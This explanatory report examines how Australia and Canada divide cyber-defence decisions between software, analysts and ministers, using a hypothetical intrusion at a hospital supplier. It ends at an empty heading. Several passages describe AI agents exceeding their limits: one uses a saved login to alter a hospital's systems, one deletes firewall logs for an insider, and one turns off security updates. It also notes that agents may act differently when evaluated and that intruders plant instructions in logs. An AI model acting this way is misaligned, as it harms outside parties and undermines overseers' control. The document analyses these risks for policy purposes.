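# Machine and human decisions in national cyber defence: where governments draw the line and why it is disputed

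## What active defence covers and which decisions it involves

Active cyber defence, or active defence, means measures that interfere with an attack on computer systems as well as guard against it. At the mild end, software blocks traffic from an address known for sending malware. At the other end, a government agency breaks into a server that an attacker is using and disables it. Passive defence (encryption, backups, staff training) makes systems harder to attack without acting against any particular attacker.

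Software has carried out the mildest active defence measures on its own for decades, with little objection. Governments leave decisions on the strongest measures to senior officials, judges or ministers. Countries differ on which of the many measures in between a machine may take without human approval. They argue mostly about whether waiting for approval makes defence too slow, and who is responsible when an automatic response does harm.

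### One name for several things

The difference between passive and active defence can be small. *Active Cyber Defense*, a 2017 book chapter by Denning and Strawser, adapts its definition from American air-defence doctrine: active defence is direct action to destroy, nullify or weaken a threat, and passive defence is everything else. On their account, a firewall rule that closes an unused port to all traffic is passive, because it removes a weakness without targeting anyone. If an intrusion prevention system then detects hostile traffic and changes the rule to block it, the rule becomes part of an active defence. A login page that locks an account after three wrong passwords also has an active element. By this definition, a great many organisations already run active defences.

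Sven Herpig, who leads cybersecurity research at the Berlin think tank interface, defines active defence differently. His *Active Cyber Defense Operations* (2021) counts only technical measures that a government carries out or orders against a specific and ongoing malicious operation or campaign, in order to neutralise it, soften its effects or trace it. This includes ordering internet providers to block malicious traffic and planting malware on the perpetrators' own machines, but not firewalls or malware scanners. Herpig kept the definition broad so that people would debate particular measures instead of accepting or rejecting the whole category. Aspen Digital's *Understanding Offensive Cyber Action*, written by an American policy group, limits defence, active or passive, to measures inside a network and treats offence as a separate category. Lachow's *Active Cyber Defense*, an older American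 paper, found no commonly accepted definition and only one formal one, from 2011.

Governments are no more consistent in how they use the term. In Britain it is the name of a public service. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, set out to tackle many of the attacks that hit the country "in a relatively automated way" (NCSC, *Active Cyber Defence* overview). For example, the programme filters web look-ups for public bodies and gets fraudulent sites taken down. *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0*, by NCSC officials Whitehouse and Ellison, describes the centre's aim as a suite of services that help organisations protect themselves. Netcraft, the contractor that handles takedowns, reports its own figures in *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) as 1.2 million takedowns in a year, with more than half of phishing addresses gone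 within an hour.

Elsewhere, the debate over active defence also covers intrusion into attackers' systems. In its National Security Strategy of December 2022, Japan promised to penetrate and neutralise attackers' servers "in advance" (quoted in Herpig 2023, *Active Cyber Defense*). Herpig's own definition requires an attack already under way, so Japan's wording does not fit it. Canada's Communications Security Establishment Act instead uses the terms "defensive" and "active" cyber operations for ministerially authorised action on foreign systems.

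The German dispute has centred on the word "hackback". A government bill of June 2026, as printed by the Bundesrat (2026), would give the federal police forces new powers to stop attacks. The federal cybersecurity office can already redirect harmful traffic. The interior minister, Dobrindt (2026), denied that the bill allowed hackback when he presented it to parliament in *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*. He used the word to mean revenge, such as striking an attacker's energy supply after an attack on a German hospital. He classed disrupting and destroying the systems from which an attack comes as active cyber defence. Journalists did not adopt the distinction, and heise online used the title *Permission for Hackback*. In his comments on the draft, *Statement by Dr. Sven Herpig*, Herpig treated the two terms as synonyms and complained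 of deliberate obfuscation. Most specialists use "hackback" to mean responding to an attack by breaking into a system that the attacker owns or uses. The bill's strongest powers are hackback in that sense, whatever the motive.

### An intrusion at a hospital supplier

The term "active defence" is too vague to show which actions it covers, so it is easier to start with what defenders do. Suppose a company sells dialysis filters and tubing to forty hospitals, and its ordering server exchanges messages with their stock systems. At 2:10 on a Saturday morning, someone logs in with the password of a warehouse manager who is asleep.

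Monitoring software detects that the manager's account is running a tool for harvesting passwords. It raises an alert, one of three hundred that night, and another program ranks them in a few seconds. A false positive, meaning legitimate activity that a detection system labels as an attack, wastes an analyst's time. If the program wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, the supplier suffers whatever the attacker does next. An analyst can reopen the alert, but the attacker will have had the hours in between to act.

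The next step is containment, which means stopping an intruder from spreading. Software can cut the manager's laptop off the network and suspend the account within seconds, while the analyst on duty needs minutes, or longer if nobody is on duty. The intruder keeps moving during that delay. Specialists call the interval between the first compromised machine and the second the breakout time. Isolating the laptop by mistake annoys one person, and reconnecting it takes minutes. By twenty to three, however, the intruder has reached the ordering server, and isolating that machine stops deliveries to forty hospitals. The same commands isolate and reconnect both machines, but reconnecting the server on Monday does not help a dialysis ward that ran short on Sunday. Denning and Strawser, who are generally relaxed about active defence, make an exception for computers that support life-critical functions,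 where a defensive action can in the worst case kill. Waiting can also do harm if the intruder encrypts the server and deliveries stop for weeks.

The malware on the laptop has been connecting to an internet address. The supplier passes that address to the national cybersecurity agency, which can have it blocked for everybody. Britain has such a system, called Share and Defend. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts*, the NCSC collects harmful domains and web addresses, internet providers load them into their filters, and customers who click on a listed site cannot connect. Computer Weekly describes the exchange as close to real time. Removing a wrong entry restores access just as quickly, but someone has to notice the error first. Until then, it affects people who have no connection to the attack, such as the customers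 of an honest shop. Denning and Strawser raise the case of an address that sends both legitimate and hostile traffic, and suggest blocking only the hostile part or working with the owner.

In this case, the owner is a small accountancy firm in the same country. The intruder took over its office server months ago and uses it as a relay. Nobody at the firm answers the phone at the weekend. The mildest option is for the firm's internet provider to put the server in a "walled garden", where it can reach nothing except instructions for cleaning it up. The provider can do this in minutes and undo it just as quickly. With a court's permission, the police could go further and enter the server to delete the malware.

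That took weeks in the best-known case. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that Hafnium, a group operating from China, was breaking into its Exchange mail servers. The FBI and the American cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning on 10 March. At the end of the month hundreds of computers in the United States still carried web shells, small programs that let an outsider control a server, and the FBI obtained a warrant to remove them remotely. Herpig points out that the FBI did not repair the underlying flaw, so another intruder could have got in the same way. The FBI deliberately did no more than this because each further change to someone else's machine risks breaking something. In the invented case, a botched deletion would hurt the accountants and their clients, who are already victims.

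The relay receives commands from a server that the attacker rents from a hosting company abroad. The government can ask the company to switch it off, ask the local police to seize it, or break in and disable it. A cooperative host may act within an hour, but others may never act. Breaking in takes time because the operators must first study the target, and Herpig estimates that some operations take months or longer to prepare. Whether the operators can undo the result depends on how they built the tool. They cannot undo the wiping of a disk, and a foreign government offended by the operation may remain so. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, once designed an operation in three stages that began with a reversible prank and ended with an irreversible effect.

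An operation abroad can also hit the wrong party. In this story, a government that struck back at the first address would have hit the accountants. Attribution, or establishing who is behind an attack, is hard when attackers work through chains of hijacked computers. *Verfassungsrechtlicher Rahmen staatlicher Cyberabwehr* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), quotes the researcher Janine Schmoldt, who notes that the visible address may belong to an uninvolved machine while the attacker's stays hidden.

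The night's decisions fall into five kinds of action:

1. detecting and sorting alerts;
2. containing an attack in one's own network;
3. blocking traffic on behalf of others;
4. changing someone else's system inside the country;
5. acting on a system abroad.

The groups are numbered by how far the action reaches beyond the defender's own property, and a higher number does not always mean more harm. For example, isolating the ordering server, in the second group, could do more damage than disabling a rented machine that has no other user.

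### How Herpig classifies the actions

Herpig's 2021 paper uses more detailed criteria: whether a measure is intrusive and reversible, whether its target is critical infrastructure, which agency leads, whether the owner cooperates, how certain the attribution is, and whether the measure is automated, semi-automated or manual. Herpig does not assign a fixed risk to any of the answers. For instance, an operation carries the same technical risk whether the police or the army runs it, but in some countries using the army would be a constitutional scandal.

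This scheme classifies machines by where they are located, regardless of who controls them. "Blue" space is the defending government's own jurisdiction, "green" is an ally's, "red" is that of the country where the attack originates, and "grey" is everyone else's. If an attacker rents a server from a hosting company in an allied country, the server is in green space, and the defending government should normally tell the ally before conducting an operation.

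In 2023 Herpig turned the scheme into nine proposed, nonbinding norms. Operations should respond to an attack but never be punitive, and should take place domestically where possible. Governments should publish a framework for them, with a legal basis and oversight, and should consider that their actions may become customary international law. A technically able agency should do the work under a central authority. It should know the adversary's systems well, use limited and tested tools, and target precisely. The ninth norm makes intrusion a last resort.

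In the hospital supplier example, most of Herpig's proposals do not affect the first two kinds of action. A company protecting its own network is outside their scope, and blocking by providers is within it but not intrusive. For intrusive measures, such as cleaning the accountants' server, Herpig wants a warrant beforehand, or a prompt review afterwards if danger is imminent, and notice to the owner, for example within 90 days of the operation's end. Herpig also wants action abroad to require approval from the top of government. Herpig accepts automation only where it is consistent with responsible control, and wants more checks as automation increases, including human supervision.

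### What "a human decides" can mean

Engineers and officials usually describe that supervision by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves that particular action. For example, the software proposes isolating the ordering server and waits for the analyst's approval. With a human on the loop, the software isolates the server by itself while the analyst watches and can stop or reverse the action. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the action before or while it happens, and the analyst learns of it afterwards. Having a human on the loop is useful only to the extent that the person can intervene, and an analyst watching a disk being wiped in two seconds has no real chance to stop it.

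These terms describe single actions, but many of the decisions that matter come earlier. Advance authorisation is permission given beforehand for a class of actions under stated conditions, so that no single action needs fresh approval. It means that several people could truthfully say they decided what happened that night. The analyst, who knew which server was at stake, pressed a button at 2.41. In March, the supplier's head of security had written the rule that any machine running a password-harvesting tool loses its connection. He or she knew the tool, but could not know which wards would be short of filters on a given weekend. In January, a minister may have signed an authorisation for a year of operations against a list of criminal groups, a year being the maximum under Canadian law. The minister would have known the policy but none of the details. An official strategy's promise that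 humans will decide could refer to any of these three people.

The American operation against the Coreflood botnet in April 2011 shows how the levels combine. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, and this one had more than two million, which its operators used to steal passwords and money. As Denning and Strawser recount, a federal court in Connecticut allowed a non-profit organisation to replace the criminals' command servers with its own. Whenever an infected machine contacted the new servers for instructions, they sent a command that stopped the malware. The malware restarted each time the machine rebooted, and the servers sent the command again. A judge had approved the operation, but nobody approved the command to each computer, and the computers' owners had not consented. The government did not delete the malware, partly because it feared damaging the machines. A single human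 decision therefore covered a very large class of actions, which was tolerable because every action was the same and had very little effect.

### Fixed rules and AI agents

Spam filters and firewalls had seemed to show, on much the same grounds, that defences could run unattended. A person can read the rule "block this address", know what it will do, and test it against last month's traffic to count the false positives. Modern spam filters are harder to read because they learn from examples, but the uncertainty is confined to how they sort messages. A filter can only deliver a message or set it aside. Even a destructive tool can be limited in this way. Herpig cites an analysis by the researcher JD Work of Meteor, the malware that struck Iran's railways in 2021. Meteor was heavily scripted to hit only specified elements.

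An AI agent, by contrast, is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal using software tools. Suppose the supplier gives one administrator rights and the goal of stopping intruders while keeping deliveries moving. The agent reads the logs, suspends the manager's account and changes a firewall setting. Then it finds a saved login for a hospital's stock system and uses it to shut off an account there that looks suspicious. Each step follows sensibly from the last, but the final one alters another organisation's network, so the agent has moved from the second kind of action to the fourth. No one at the hospital agreed to that step, and whoever approved the agent's goal neither approved it nor knew it was possible.

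Testing helps less than it does with a rule, because the next intrusion may produce a sequence that no test contained. The intruder can also write to some of the logs the agent reads, and may plant text there to mislead it. (Rules are open to abuse as well. An intruder who knows that three wrong passwords lock an account can lock out the whole night shift.)

Part of the difficulty predates AI agents. In 2021 Herpig compared two kinds of automatic repair. In one, police who have seized a botnet's command servers send a patch to every machine already in the botnet. In the other, a self-spreading program called a nematode scans for vulnerable devices, breaks into them and patches them. Both run without a person at each step, but the nematode also finds its own targets, and Herpig considers the risks very different. An AI agent can vary its method as well as its targets. The kill switch Herpig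 proposes for automated measures would still work on an agent if somebody saw the need in time. Tight permissions are a more reliable limit, because an agent without the hospital's login cannot use it.

An agent might still have done better than the rule written in March, which would have cut off the ordering server regardless of what the wards needed. If the agent could read the delivery schedule, it might have blocked only the intruder's connection and let the morning's orders through.

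## Australia: fast automatic blocking and supervised AI

Australian officials are far more cautious about AI agents than about blocking lists of addresses. The federal government wants telecoms companies to stop hostile traffic automatically and in bulk. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to let AI act alone only in small ways that staff have approved beforehand and can undo. By law, the prime minister and two other ministers must agree before a government team can step in to defend a private company's network. The limits on AI are mainly advice, and the blocking scheme is mostly a plan.

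### Blocking upstream of the customer

In its 2023–2030 Cyber Security Strategy, the Australian government aimed to share threat information and block threats at machine speed. During the first of the strategy's three phases, or "horizons", which ended in 2025, it launched a network for health organisations to share threat information. Each organisation still decides what to do with the information it receives. A hospital that learns of a hostile internet address, for example, can block it, monitor it or ignore it.

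Blocking on behalf of others takes that decision away from the hospital. The Department of Home Affairs includes it in the *2023–2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy Horizon 2 Action Plan* (2026), which lists 19 actions for 2026 to 2028. The department intends to strengthen law and policy so that telecoms providers and others "upstream" of the customer can block threats "at scale and speed". The stated purpose is to defend those who cannot defend themselves. In the hospital supplier's case, the internet provider could have cut the laptop's connection to the intruder's server before anyone at the supplier noticed the malware, if the server's address was already on a blocklist.

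Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, presented the plan on 11 June 2026. In the Department of Home Affairs' transcript, *Launch of Horizon 2 of the Australian Cyber Security Strategy* (2026), he compares upstream blocking to modern email, where the server removes spam before it reaches the inbox. The comparison works for speed, since nobody wants to approve the removal of each junk message, but it works less well for mistakes. Someone waiting for an invoice can check the spam folder, while a wrongly blocked website has no equivalent. The action plan does not specify who would compile the blocklist, how much evidence an entry would need or how a business could get off it, which are the decisions left to people once software does the blocking.

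The department also wants to identify a national "opt in" pilot for threat blocking and work out whether it needs legislation. It has not specified who would opt in. If customers have to opt in themselves, the pilot will miss many of the people it is meant for, because those who have never heard of threat blocking will not ask for it. If providers opt in on their customers' behalf, the pilot will cover many more people, but they will not have agreed to it.

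Companies are also unsure which defensive measures they may legally take. The department, with contributions from the Directorate and the federal police, promises a public statement on which cyber defence activities Australian law permits. It is meant to let companies respond to attacks and defend their own networks with confidence. This covers containment, and there is no suggestion that a company could enter an attacker's server. The statement could still encourage automation, because a head of security who is unsure whether a measure is legal is unlikely to let software take it automatically.

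### Objections to the plan's pace and scope

More than two years after the strategy, the department was still looking for a blocking pilot, while British internet providers were already loading the NCSC's list into their filters. The department's own warnings make this pace harder to defend. The Department of Home Affairs' *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026), a policy advisory to federal agencies, predicts a "vulnerability storm" as the most advanced AI models make known weaknesses more dangerous. According to the advisory, as reported in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the time between discovering a weakness and using it in an attack is shrinking from days to hours.

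The government argues that basic security matters more than new technology. Burke said that AI gives attackers better tools for exploiting the same old vulnerabilities. He gave the example of a transport company breached in March 2026. Because it had kept detailed logs, it could quickly establish when the intruder had got in and how far they had gone, and it isolated only what it needed to. Without such logs, a company has to assume that the intruder has reached everything and respond much more drastically.

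This is a good argument about containment, because better records allow a smaller intervention, whether by a person or a program. It does little to justify slow progress on blocking, because companies keep the logs and telecoms providers would do the blocking, so neither has to wait for the other. The department's need to check the law first is a better reason for the slow progress, since upstream blocking can harm people who have nothing to do with an attack.

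A second objection is that training workers may be the wrong priority if attacks are speeding up. The plan's first objective is to make workers the "human firewall", the country's first line of cyber defence, and to challenge the idea that security is only a matter for IT staff and software. Burke defended the emphasis on training by saying that human error causes 60% of data breaches. In the plan, the department more carefully calls human error "a factor in" 60% of breaches, a figure from the American company Verizon. For example, a breach may have required both an employee clicking on a bad link and an unpatched computer.

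One of Burke's own examples fits the objection better than the defence, because security tools acted before people investigated. In July 2025 someone rang an Australian energy supplier and asked which version of its remote access software it was using. The supplier's security tools cut the call off. Staff then checked the records and found a similar call from 26 June.

The government has a stronger case for concentrating on small businesses. Burke said that they account for 64.5% of cyber incidents and $12 billion of an estimated $25 billion in annual costs. They also give attackers a way into the larger organisations they supply. Burke expects pressure from those larger customers to work better than advertising, so the plan includes joint exercises with suppliers and a simple security certificate called CyberSmart. Training and certificates should prevent some intrusions, but they do not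 give a ten-person firm an analyst who can approve containment outside working hours. Firms like that have the most to gain from blocking by their internet provider, which is one of the least developed parts of the plan.

### What AI may do in an organisation's own network

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, from May 2026, gives the most detailed advice on dividing work between people and AI. The Directorate wrote it with partners including the Canadian and British cyber security centres, according to *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre. The guidance follows the six functions of the *Information Security Manual*, the Directorate's catalogue of security measures: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

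Under "govern", AI compares how different parts of an organisation rate their risks, examines suppliers and answers staff questions about policy. Under "identify", it finds unmonitored devices, ranks software patches by urgency and can work out how several small weaknesses might combine into one serious attack. Under "protect", it scans code for flaws, finds accounts with more access than they need and recommends better ways to divide up a network. For these tasks AI mostly analyses and recommends, and a wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it.

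Under "Detect", the Directorate expects AI to separate suspicious behaviour from normal activity, and analysts to validate what it finds. In its example, a security team's platform ranks alerts from across the network and passes the most important to analysts, and over time the team comes to trust it to suppress false positives. This gives AI more influence than it might seem to have. If nobody samples the suppressed alerts, the platform decides which possible attacks to ignore, with a human out of the loop.

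AI begins to act under "respond". It can run several playbooks (response procedures written in advance) at machine speed and across several incidents at once. People still make the high-impact decisions, and in uncertain cases human responders review the containment measures that AI proposes. Under "recover", AI can start automated repairs, but a person must approve destructive or irreversible changes. The Directorate's examples are restoring a system and rolling data back to an earlier version, either of which can erase recent work.

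The Directorate applies two general rules to all six functions. It wants a human in the loop for "high impact or state-changing actions", and it wants autonomous actions to be "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". The rules make more sense together if preapproval counts as advance authorisation for small changes, while a person approves each larger one. Taken literally, the first rule would require approval even for isolating a single laptop, because that changes the state of the network, and few autonomous actions would be left for the second rule to cover.

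On that reading, the hospital supplier's software could automatically suspend the warehouse manager's account under a preapproved rule, but would need the analyst's approval to isolate the ordering server. The AI agent's use of a saved login to shut off an account at a hospital would break the rules because nobody had approved it. But the Directorate sets no threshold for "high impact", so each organisation must decide which of its machines matter most. If the head of security does not know that forty hospitals depend on the ordering server, the software may treat it like any other computer.

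The Directorate recommends backing up the rules with technical limits. These include sandboxing, which means running software in a closed environment where it can affect only what its operators allow, as well as minimal access rights, limits on what the AI can execute, and records that let staff trace an action and reverse it. It also advises organisations to guard against instructions planted in the logs they feed to the AI, and to test how their defences would work if the AI failed.

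Human approval has weaknesses too, and the Directorate lists overreliance on AI and "oversight fatigue" among the risks. An analyst who has accepted two hundred sensible suggestions in one night may not look closely at the next. Buyers should therefore ask vendors how their products discourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests, and who is accountable when the AI makes a mistake. In its May guidance, the Directorate leaves accountability for outcomes with "the human cyber defender". In its *Cyber security principles* (2026), it makes the board or executive committee accountable for ensuring that AI is "secure, controllable, human-supervised" and ethically used. These positions are consistent if the analyst is accountable for a particular decision and the board for the conditions the analyst worked under, including the number of requests per night.

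The Directorate has also begun to expect organisations to use AI. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, by the technology specialist Ghaith Kayed, describes three measures that the Directorate added to the manual in June 2026. They call for "suitable" AI models to augment incident detection, vulnerability searches (including simulated attacks) and software security testing. Kayed points out that the wording goes beyond suggesting a trial, and that "augment" implies helping specialists rather than replacing them. The manual does not specify what makes a model suitable. Organisations select and adapt its measures according to their own risks, so the new ones do not oblige every Australian company to buy an AI tool.

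### Stricter advice for AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published on 1 May, is stricter about agents. The Directorate wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The six agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

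Their examples show how an agent can do damage while following instructions. In one, a company lets an agent install security patches and gives it wide permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch on every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records an investigator would need. The company has given the agent more access than patching requires, and the agent takes orders from someone outside the IT team. In another, an agent meant to keep a system running turns off security updates because they cause restarts.

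In a third case, an organisation checks the permissions of its AI customer support agent only once, when the agent starts up. An attacker then takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, and the agent keeps using the old approval to reach customers' accounts. Checking permission at each request would give the organisation another chance to stop this. The same problem matters for advance authorisation generally, because an approval that was sensible when given may later cover something quite different.

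The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so a successful test is less reassuring. They recommend introducing agents gradually, with continuous assessment, close monitoring and human oversight, according to Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance*.

The limit "low-risk and non-sensitive" is hard to apply to cyber defence. An agent that contains an intrusion needs the power to suspend accounts or disconnect machines, and the logs it reads are often sensitive. A strict reading would confine agents to jobs such as drafting reports. The Directorate's guidance on AI in cyber defence allows more, although it refers readers to the stricter document for agents. It describes a team that gives an AI model "relatively broad permissions" to search the organisation's systems for possible routes of attack. The model in that example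 only analyses, but a map of every weak point would be very useful to an intruder. The Directorate does not explain how the two pieces of advice fit together. An organisation could come close to following both by letting an agent suspend ordinary staff accounts while denying it any access to administrators' accounts and important servers.

### Six steps that are not levels of autonomy

The policy advisory on frontier AI came with an annex from the Directorate that sets out a six-step timetable for improving security. None of the steps gives AI more autonomy, although iTnews called the annex a "six-step maturity model", which suggests that a more mature organisation may give its AI more freedom.

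New Zealand based its own version on the Australian advisory, as it acknowledges in New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026). The accompanying chart, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, gives the six steps as follows:

1. secure systems with approved settings (short term);
2. reduce vulnerabilities (short term);
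3. replace or isolate outdated technology (short term);
4. prepare for incidents (medium term);
5. adopt AI for cyber defence (medium term);
6. modernise the design of systems (longer term).

Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*, a summary of the Australian annex, lists the same six actions. The first two allow some automation without AI. Software may detect and respond to unapproved changes in settings, and it may install patches automatically where the effect on operations is low. The fifth action covers AI that finds flaws in software, assesses systems for vulnerabilities and helps to monitor them, including by sorting alerts, but it does not mention containment. The May guidance therefore goes further than the timetable by letting AI run response playbooks.

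In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a longer list of eight priorities for company directors. One addition is to give staff and services, including AI agents, only the access they need. This comes before adopting AI for defence, which remains a medium-term priority and must still be "human-supervised".

The Australian Signals Directorate is less consistent about timing. It added AI-assisted detection to the manual in June, and in July it urged organisations to adopt AI-enabled security tools and verify their results. But a company that follows the August list would first spend money on replacing old systems. The Directorate does agree with the Department of Home Affairs that good defence does not require the most advanced models.

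### Decisions that need ministers

Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the government can step in when a serious incident threatens the national interest and the owner of an important system is not dealing with it. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Government Assistance* describes three powers that the secretary of the home affairs department, its most senior official, can use once the minister for home affairs has authorised them.

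The mildest measure is an order to hand over information about the incident. With an action direction, the secretary orders the company to act, for example by disconnecting a system. The minister must first consult the company and conclude that it is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. The direction must also be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. A company that obeys is immune from civil claims over what it did.

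The strongest power is an intervention request, which lets a government agency act directly on the company's computers. This is the fourth kind of action, changing someone else's system inside the country. The minister for home affairs needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister, and must be satisfied that an action direction would not work. The power covers only computer-related activities, and the government describes it as an absolute last resort. *Responding to Serious Cyber Security Incidents* (2022), a guide to these provisions, lists section 35AJ of the Act under the heading "Minister to exercise powers personally", so the minister cannot delegate the authorisation to an official or to software.

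Parliament amended the Act in 2024 through a law that includes a schedule on managing the consequences of incidents that affect critical infrastructure (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). The 2022 guide tied ministerial authorisation to cyber security incidents. The centre now describes the powers as a response to serious incidents more generally, but still limits intervention requests to cyber security incidents.

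Most of the outside checks come after the event. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees the agency's actions in an intervention, and the minister reports to parliament every year on the use of the powers. According to the law firm Lander & Rogers, the secretary must also send the parliamentary committee on intelligence and security a written report on each incident. The firm notes that companies cannot challenge these decisions under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, the usual statute for contesting federal decisions in court.

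Consulting a company and getting three ministers to agree takes time, but the delay matters less here than in ordinary containment because the power is meant for cases where the company's own response has failed or is about to fail. Burke also described speaking daily to chief executives during major disruptions, so some of the consultation may happen before a formal request. Once the ministers have agreed to a particular measure, software could still carry it out, as the Coreflood servers did when they sent their commands after a judge had approved the operation. The department is exploring proposed changes to a separate set of ministerial powers, in Part 3 of the Act, to make them more agile and precise.

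In the Horizon 2 plan, the government says it will maintain its offensive capabilities against cybercrime abroad. The federal police lead that work and the Directorate contributes. The Intelligence Services Act 2001 gives the Directorate its authority to disrupt criminals outside Australia. The Act requires ministerial authorisation before the Directorate gathers intelligence on an Australian. For other activities, the responsible minister, normally the defence minister, must issue written directions on when the Directorate needs authorisation, and one authorisation can cover a whole class of activities. Ministerial control of an offensive operation can therefore mean approving that operation, or approving its class months earlier.

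## Canada: automatic blocking at home, ministers' approval for action abroad

In Australia, three ministers must agree before a government team can enter a private company's network. Canadian ministers, by contrast, keep their closest control over action abroad. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which carries out that action, also defends federal networks at home, where its software automatically blocks hostile connections and removes malware.

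CSE intercepts foreign communications for the Canadian government and is its technical authority on cyber security, a role it performs largely through its Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019), or CSE Act, covers both the automatic blocking and the operations abroad. According to the government's consolidated text, Parliament has not amended the Act since it took effect in August 2019, so the rules predate the AI agents that now worry Australian officials.

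### How the federal sensors work

The Auditor General of Canada's *Cyber Security of Government Networks and Systems* (2025) describes three types of sensor. The network sensor, which CSE introduced in 2010, usually works with the internet service that Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, provides to other departments. The host sensor, introduced in 2012, runs on laptops and servers. The cloud sensor, introduced in 2019, collects records of activity in the computing services that departments rent from outside companies.

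In 2022 the Government of Canada published a partly censored report by the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians that describes the sensors more fully. The sensors check traffic and files against known threats. They also detect unusual network behaviour, which CSE's analytical systems study for signs of new attacks. CSE updates every sensor with what it learns, so an attack on one department can improve the defences of the others.

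When a sensor finds a threat, an analyst can respond manually or the sensor can respond automatically. CSE calls the automatic response "dynamic defence" and limits it to "verified, preset triggers". The sensor may block a connection where the network meets the internet, or remove malware from a computer. No human approves an automatic action as it happens, but CSE staff have checked the trigger beforehand, which is a technical form of advance authorisation.

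In the latest year with an exact figure, April 2023 to March 2024, the network sensors blocked about 2.4 trillion suspicious events. That is roughly 76,000 a second, or 6.6 billion a day, slightly more than the daily average of 6.3 billion that CTV News' *Canada cyberspy agency blocked trillions of 'malicious actions' against feds last year* gives for the year before. Shared Services Canada's internet service blocked 6.6 trillion between October 2023 and September 2024, but the two totals may overlap because the sensors and the service usually work together.

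The Auditor General's count includes everything from simple network scans, which attackers run constantly to look for weak points, to sophisticated attacks. Incidents, meaning events that do harm or break the rules, are far rarer. The Communications Security Establishment (2026) reports that it responded to 3,216 incidents in the year to March 2026, including 1,528 that affected the federal government. The trillions of blocks are therefore a poor measure of how many serious attacks the sensors stopped, and they do not show how many blocks were mistakes, but there are far too many for analysts to approve each one.

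The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) also uses machine learning to find malware that ordinary antivirus products miss, since foreign states often write new malware to attack the Canadian government. Its AI strategy describes a tool that quarantines suspicious files as soon as it detects them, so that they can be analysed later. Analysts cannot examine every file, so CSE later rescans some of them with commercial antivirus software. If the software now classifies a file as malware, CSE knows that its tool was right and uses the result to improve it.

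This is a sensible way to confirm correct detections, but it is less useful for finding false positives. A file that the antivirus software never flags may be harmless, or it may be malware that the antivirus company has not discovered. Quarantine makes this uncertainty easier to accept because staff can release a file. But a civil servant who needs the document urgently still has to notice that it is missing and ask for it.

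### What CSE needs before it can install a sensor

CSE needs the informed consent of a system's owner before it installs a sensor, even in another federal department. It also needs a cyber security authorisation from the minister of national defence, because the sensors collect the content of emails and other traffic, some of it private. Under the CSE Act, the minister can issue this authorisation for up to a year. The Intelligence Commissioner, an independent quasi-judicial official, then reviews whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable. The authorisation is not valid until the commissioner approves it in writing.

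The commissioner's approval covers the collection of information more than the blocking. A separate provision of the Act lets CSE isolate malicious software, prevent it from harming a system and reduce any harm it does. The minister and the commissioner decide once a year whether CSE may read the traffic, but they do not examine each event that triggers a block.

For a private company, the minister must also have designated its systems as important to the government, and the owner must ask for help in writing. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because by 2020 the minister had designated whole classes of systems across ten sectors, including health, manufacturing, food and transport. The invented hospital supplier would probably qualify if it were in Canada, but CSE could not put a sensor on its ordering server until the company asked for one.

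In 2019, CSE detected a foreign state's attempt to get into the network of a Canadian company that served several critical infrastructure operators. It blocked related activity on all government networks and established that no department had been affected. But before it could protect the company, it had to explain the problem, receive a request and obtain the minister's approval. The committee of parliamentarians did not criticise CSE for the time this took, but called on the government to find practical ways of responding "at the speed of cyber" while keeping adequate ministerial control.

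The Act already lets the minister issue an emergency cyber security authorisation for up to five days without the commissioner's review, when waiting for that review would defeat the purpose. CSE can apply for it orally, although the company's request must still be in writing. Getting authorisations before an attack also helps. The committee found that, by May 2021, CSE had used its sensors under an authorisation at only one institution outside the federal government. In 2025–26 the minister issued five authorisations to protect non-federal institutions.

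Most companies have no sensor from the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), so CSE can only warn them. In 2025–26 it sent more than 97,000 alerts to 1,363 subscribed organisations. It also warns organisations when an intruder seems to be preparing to encrypt their files for ransom. In one case described in its previous annual report, a partner told CSE about malware at a critical infrastructure institution. CSE contacted the institution after hours, and staff quickly disabled the affected accounts and devices. CSE estimates that the 336 such warnings it sent in 2024–25 averted between 74 and 148 ransomware incidents. In 2025–26 it sent only 67, and explained that the number can vary as its intelligence partnerships change.

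Automatic blocking does not cover the whole federal government. The Auditor General found that 119 of 204 federal organisations did not have to use the central security services, and 43 of those had no CSE sensor. The Auditor General also found that, during a serious attack in January 2024, the intruder kept access to personal information for longer because the responsible agencies coordinated poorly and did not share what they knew. Faster approval would not have fixed this. Five months after the attack, Shared Services Canada paused a project meant to detect suspicious events and trigger automatic responses.

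### How ministers approve an operation abroad

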